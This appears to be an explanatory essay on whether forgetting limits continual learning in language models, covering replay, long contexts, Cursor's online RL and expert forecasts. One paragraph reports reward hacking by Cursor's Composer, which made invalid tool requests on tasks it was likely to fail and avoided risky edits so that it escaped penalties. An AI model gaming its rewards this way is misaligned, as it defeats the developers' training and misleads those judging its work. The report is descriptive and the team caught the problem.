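Forgetting accounts for a little over half of FOREVER's remaining shortfall of 8.4 points, since scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 5 points after the model had learned them. The rest must come from learning the tasks less well in the first place. A model that trains on all the tasks together can use each one to help with the others from the start.

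The case for updating a model is stronger in pretraining, where replay has matched retraining on loss with much less compute. Suppose a developer starts with 100 units of text and collects another 100 every year for nine years. Retraining from scratch each year means processing 5,500 units in total. Updating the same model each year, with old text making up 25% of each update, takes 1,300. But Lin and colleagues object that a model with more experience has more to rehearse. In the last year of this example, the 33 units of replayed text are less than 4% of the 900 units of old text, compared with 17% in the German experiment.

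The best evidence on longer sequences comes from Apple's TiC-LM benchmark, which uses 114 successive snapshots of the web. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, updating a model on each snapshot in turn can match the loss of retraining with a third to a half of the compute.

A developer may still prefer to train a new model from scratch. An updated model keeps its old size and design, and the twofold or threefold saving from updating is smaller than the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for new methods. Some of that gain comes from better text and later training, which an old model can use too, but some of it requires a new model.

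### How long the tests lasted

Most of the tests used small models or short sequences.

| Method | Largest model (weights) | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Replay in pretraining, Ibrahim and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 collections of text |
| Self-generated replay, Marek and colleagues | about 1 billion | 4 simple tasks, on a model with 2 million |
| FOREVER, Feng and colleagues | 13 billion | 15 tasks |
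| LoRA, Biderman and colleagues | 7 billion | 1 new subject |
| Sparse memory, Lin and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts |
| Self-distillation, Shenfeld and colleagues | 14 billion | 3 skills, on a model with 7 billion |

The longest sequences are also the most uniform. A thousand trivia facts are all the same kind of lesson, and TiC-LM covers years of the web but only trains models to predict web text. None of these experiments followed a model through months of varied work in which it learned new skills, corrected mistakes and adapted to different users. *CLaaS* (2026) moves in that direction by using reinforcement learning to update a model on experience from its own use while replaying earlier experience.

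Small losses matter more as updates become more frequent. Self-distillation lowered the average score on older tests by 1.0 points after the model learned chemistry and by 0.1 points after it learned each of two other skills. A loss of 0.1 points may be measurement noise. If it were real and every update caused the same loss, a model updated daily would lose about 36 points in a year. But the losses might level off, or later training might restore what earlier training had damaged. A sequence of three skills is too short to show which would happen.

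## Is forgetting what keeps released models from learning continuously?

Forgetting is one reason why released models don't keep learning, but it probably isn't the main one. Developers also struggle to teach a model from a few examples or from vague feedback, and it would be expensive to give every user a separately trained model. The argument that forgetting will hold AI back has five steps:

1. Most valuable work requires learning on the job.
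2. Learning on the job requires changing a model's weights.
3. Changing the weights makes the model forget.
4. Nobody can prevent this forgetting cheaply.
5. AI progress will therefore stall.

Few people defend the whole argument, but the forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* comes close. It lists continual learning among six problems that researchers must solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the best-known advocate of the view that models need to learn on the job, but he doesn't blame forgetting. Patel (2025) wrote in June that, for current models, he saw "no obvious way to slot in online, continuous learning".

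Narrow fine-tuning causes severe forgetting. Replay and self-distillation prevent most of it in a single update, though the tests so far have been short. The claims about work, weights and overall progress remain to be addressed.

### Does valuable work require learning on the job?

Patel bases his case partly on his experience with his own podcast. He spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated their work 5 out of 10. His human editors became excellent by noticing many small things about his audience and his taste. A model can do a little of this within a session, and its suggestions improve after he has rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but the next session starts from scratch. He compares writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written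 notes to the next.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) also describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

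Whether a pipeline is worth building depends on how many people do the task. Suppose the pipeline costs $50,000 and an hour of work costs $50. A task that takes one employee ten minutes a day adds up to about 40 hours a year, or $2,000. If 10,000 employees do the same task, the total is $20 million. Developers can therefore train models for common tasks, while people keep doing many of the small, local ones. Cheaper pipelines would make more of those tasks worth automating. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on Patel's essay, guessed that simple fine-tuning with some RL would already solve the podcast problems. He thought an AI could probably run the training itself, but no company had turned this into an easy product.

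Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that models need to learn as employees do. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that training already gives a model far more knowledge than he has of samurai, baseball and electronics. He said this broad training, combined with what the model learns from a long context, "may just be enough" for the very powerful AI he expects.

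Patel objected that labs pay for RL environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser, which would be pointless if models could soon learn such things by themselves. Amodei answered that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 trained on text from across the web and generalised much better. He expects models trained with RL to generalise better too as the tasks become more varied.

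Broad training can't teach a model facts that exist only inside one company, though. A model may know all of published immunology and still not know how a particular laboratory stains its slides. Its general knowledge might let it learn the method quickly once someone explains it, so Amodei's argument depends on how well a model can use what people tell it.

Ilya Sutskever's view is closer to Patel's. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that humans are not AGIs by the usual definition, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines deploying a superintelligence that, like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old, knows little at first and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. In his view, such a system is general because it can learn on the job.

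Some valuable work doesn't require continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a language model may discover something new in a field even if a mathematician might learn that field more efficiently. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support this. Everything a model needs for a proof is in the published literature or the problem itself, so no colleague has to explain how a particular workplace does things.

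In mid-2025, Greenblatt thought that models couldn't match what software engineers did in three hours mainly because they got confused or worked badly as agents, and that these weaknesses limited them more than slow learning did. By March 2026 the leading time horizon was about 12 hours. As developers fix these weaknesses, a model's inability to learn from last month's work will matter more.

### How much can a model learn with fixed weights?

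A long context is the simplest substitute for changing the weights. For every token it reads, a model calculates lists of numbers called keys and values, which it caches and uses to process later tokens. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, each of 80 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, with 128 numbers in each. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 330 kilobytes per token. A million tokens would fill about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights.

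Patel told Amodei that models get worse at using very long contexts, and that context lengths had grown little in about two years. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He suggested that models may do poorly with long contexts because developers trained them on shorter ones, and that the difficulty in serving long contexts is storing and moving the cache. A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read, so in his view a context of that size already gives a model something like days of experience.

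Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less satisfied with this approach. In Y Combinator's April 2026 interview *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough*, he said that a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, an eight-hour working day takes 24 million tokens and six months of work about three billion. A text record would be much shorter, but it would leave out whatever nobody wrote down. Hassabis also objects that a full context mixes important things with trivial and mistaken ones. Even with unlimited space, the model would have to search for what matters to the decision at hand, which takes computation.

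Errors in the record can also lead to new ones, as Sinha and colleagues found, though reasoning models avoided this problem.

A second approach is to have the model keep notes. The program prompts the model to summarise what it has learned, stores the summary in a file and adds it to the context of later sessions. The notes are short, and the user can read and correct them. But in later sessions the model can use only what it wrote down. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work after it compressed the session into a summary, because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expects this problem to be worse outside software, where less of what people know is in text.

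Retrieval lets a model use far more material than fits in its context. A program stores documents and old conversations in a database, searches it for passages related to the current question, and puts the best matches into the context. This works well when one passage contains the answer, but less well when the lesson is spread over hundreds of cases. For example, an editor may have learned from 200 episodes which kind of opening loses listeners, even though no single transcript contains that lesson.

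When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught a model about the natural disasters of 2025, they found that putting plain facts in its context can work as well as training it on them. But they gave the model the right article, so it didn't have to search. Their test is also weak evidence about skills that improve with months of practice. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* concludes that notes, retrieval and occasional training on the results might together be enough, but that a model can't hold arbitrarily many documents in context or train on every conversation.

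Developers can also replace the model. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* asks what learning on the fly would be worth if the model resets every two months. A new release has more recent public knowledge and usually better general abilities. One advantage of keeping experience in text is that a user's notes carry over to the new model, while changes to the old model's weights generally don't. The new model still starts with only the information about a company's habits that those notes contain.

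### Systems that already learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has been updating released models based on how people use them since at least 2025. Its Tab model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions.

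In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and by showing nothing when it is below. After each update, Cursor needs data from the new version, because the method works only on choices the current model has made. Releasing a version and collecting the next batch took 1.5 to 2 hours.

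The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Much of what the model learned was when not to make a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same loop, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds.

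By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs tests to check that the new version hasn't become worse at anything important. The cycle takes about five hours. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded about 10% faster.

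These gains are modest, but they contradict the claim that forgetting makes it impossible to keep updating a released model. The main difficulties the team describes are noisy feedback and reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers want. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as the one for reading files. Composer then learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts were never penalised. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The team caught both problems and changed the rewards.

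Cursor's conditions also make forgetting unusually easy to avoid. Composer learns from its own attempts, the work is all programming, and each update averages over many users. Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with Rich Sutton, says in their conversation with Sequoia Capital that these large batches are how Cursor gets around forgetting. He is mostly interested in learning from a single stream of experience, from one user or one robot. Adjusting a whole model to fit one example from that stream badly damages what the model learned earlier.

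Javed also wants to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other people over what it should learn. Composer can't do that yet, because its updates go into weights that everyone shares. In March 2026 Cursor was only exploring ways to adapt the model to particular organisations. The updates make Composer better at what programmers in general want, but that is still far from what someone would learn by working with one team for six months.

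### Can a network become too old to learn?

Even a network that never forgot anything could lose its ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on through 2,000 pairs, testing it each time only on the newest pair. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the last, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. The decline wasn't forgetting, because the network was never tested on old pairs.

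One cause is that some units in the network stop responding. In many designs, a unit outputs zero whenever its combined input is negative. If training makes that input negative on every example, the unit's weights receive no more corrections and it stays useless. Sutton's more general explanation is that a network's random starting weights give training a variety of possible features to build on, and years of training use up that variety.

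The remedy from Sutton's team, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the ordinary way but regularly gives a few little-used units new random weights to add variety. Some of these units prove useful, and training develops them further. Sutton would combine this with a separate learning rate for every weight, which the network would also have to learn. Most weights would then barely change in response to a new example, so he believes forgetting is curable.

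Separate learning rates wouldn't have helped the two-weight network, because its second task used only one of the weights. A lower rate on that weight would have slowed the new learning and the forgetting equally. Separate rates can help only when other weights could learn the new task, as they could in a large model. But Javed says developers can't simply apply these algorithms to an existing model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so a full test at the scale of today's leading models would be very expensive.

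*What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives several reasons to doubt that loss of plasticity is a serious problem for language models. Two standard techniques, weight decay and layer normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network), substantially reduce it. Some researchers also think that it results from the experiments' abrupt switches between tasks, and that a network would keep its plasticity if its environment changed gradually. The success of training in stages, which the essay cites as evidence against forgetting, is also evidence against loss of plasticity.

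That last argument covers a handful of stages, while a model that learns from use might go through thousands of updates. At one update every five hours, Composer would reach 2,000 in about 14 months. Its updates are far more alike than pairs of unrelated pictures, so it may never show the problem. The problem would be more likely in a model that moved between very different jobs.

### Few examples, vague feedback and private data

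Employees learn a lot from very little. A manager may say once that a report was too long, and the next one is shorter. Amodei calls it a puzzle that models need trillions of tokens when people never see trillions of words. He suspects it doesn't matter, because pretraining does part of what evolution did for the human brain. That would explain why pretraining takes so much data, but not how a trained model could learn a lasting lesson from a single remark. Cursor's method needs billions of tokens for each update.

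Feedback at work is also hard to interpret. Greenblatt thinks that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like RL. Models do this worse because they learn less from each experience and because their judgements of their own work tend not to hold up when they are trained to score well on them. He considers both to be differences of degree, and both are improving. Composer's broken tool requests show what can go wrong when the judgement is faulty, even in programming, where results are easier to check than in most office work.

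Learning from use also raises privacy problems. Replay is the most dependable protection against forgetting, but it requires storing old examples. Chen and colleagues note that this leaves privacy concerns unresolved, and that privacy law already keeps some sensitive material out of training. A hospital may not be allowed to keep the records its model learned from. If the developer merges what the model learns from all its customers, one firm's methods could also reach a competitor.

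Giving each customer separate weights would prevent that, but it is expensive. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the chips have to read all of them from memory to generate a token. If 100 users share the model, the chips can read the weights once and use them for everyone's next token. With 100 separate models, they have to read 14,000 gigabytes. Sharing one model and adding a small correction for each user, as with LoRA, greatly reduces this amount. If each correction is 1% of the model's size, the total is 280 gigabytes, twice as much as for the shared model alone. But LoRA often learns less than full training does.

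*What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that such practical costs, and not any basic flaw, may keep developers from combining the existing methods. Separate corrections and frequent updates should become cheaper, since the model size needed for a given ability keeps falling.

A model that keeps changing is also harder to test for safety. If Cursor released a version every five hours, automated tests could keep up, but the company could replace the model 33 times during a week-long evaluation. Kalajdzievski found that even harmless training material can weaken a model's safeguards. Users could also try to teach a model bad behaviour on purpose. A developer might allow frequent updates only within narrow limits and test larger changes slowly, which would make the model safer but slower to learn.

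### What this means for forecasts

Most of the leading researchers who have commented expect continual learning within a few years, though they disagree about how much depends on it.

| Who | When | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does |
| A writer of *AI 2027* | 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 |
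| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade until agents can work like employees or interns |
| Patel | December 2025 | A first version in 2026, and perhaps another 5 to 10 years to reach human level |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A "good chance" of a solution in one or two years |
| Demis Hassabis | April 2026 | Even odds that AGI needs one or two more big ideas |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in 2028 or 2029 |

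The source for Karpathy's view is Willison's *AGI is still a decade away*. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, and one of its writers replied to Patel in the comments on his essay. Several of these people have a stake in the outcome, including Amodei and Hassabis, who run companies that sell AI.

Hassabis's statements are the most informative because he has both stressed the problem and shortened his forecast. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that continuous learning "has not been cracked yet". In April he said that AGI would require it. According to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), he expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 by October. The article attributes his new confidence partly to progress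 in AI agents, but still puts continual learning first among the obstacles. If he still thinks AGI requires continual learning, he now expects someone to solve the problem within about three years.

*AI 2027* predicts that AI will solve continual learning, because models that program better than any human will speed up research and bring methods that might otherwise have come in 2032 much earlier. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to learn like a person, a problem people have worked on for most of a century. In 2026, models with fixed weights proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which weakens this objection. But a computer can check a proof in days at most. To find out whether an AI can learn a job over six months, researchers may have to run long trials, and faster thinking won't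 shorten those much.

The same writer's scenario described a likely path in which companies would add weekly and then daily rounds of fine-tuning, with more and more data from real work, and reach a clumsy form of continual learning in early 2027. Cursor was already updating Composer more than once a day in March 2026, though only for programming and with the same update for all users. This fits Patel's later prediction that continual learning will arrive gradually, as a rough feature that competitors copy and improve.

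Trends in time horizon give another estimate of when the lack of continual learning will start to limit models. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow once RL takes up a sizable share of compute. The horizon was 12 hours in March 2026. It would reach 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, in early 2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one. To finish a six-month project, a model must be able to use in the last month what it learned in the first, whether it keeps that knowledge in notes or in weights. So either developers will find a good enough form of continual learning by then, or the horizon's growth will slow.

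Even if the trend continued, its effect on office work would remain uncertain, because benchmark tasks include the information the model needs, while much of a real job depends on knowledge that nobody has explained. Patel thinks that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at the level of mid-2025. The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken had argued on Patel's podcast that even if progress stopped, companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years, because data on each task is easy enough to collect. Neither estimate comes from a calculation. Bricken's view is more convincing for tasks that thousands of people do in much the same way, and Patel's for jobs made up of many small tasks specific to one workplace.

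Forecasters who treat forgetting as a lasting limit could also miss a sudden gain. Copies of a model can pool what they learn, which people can't do, so a model that learned well on the job could in effect practise every profession at once. Patel expects this to make models far more valuable, and Sutskever thinks very rapid economic growth is possible. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, about 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as much as a person does from each experience, with as little computing, developers would already have enough compute to make it vastly superhuman. He therefore expects the first models that learn well from experience to need more examples than people do, or much more compute for each one.
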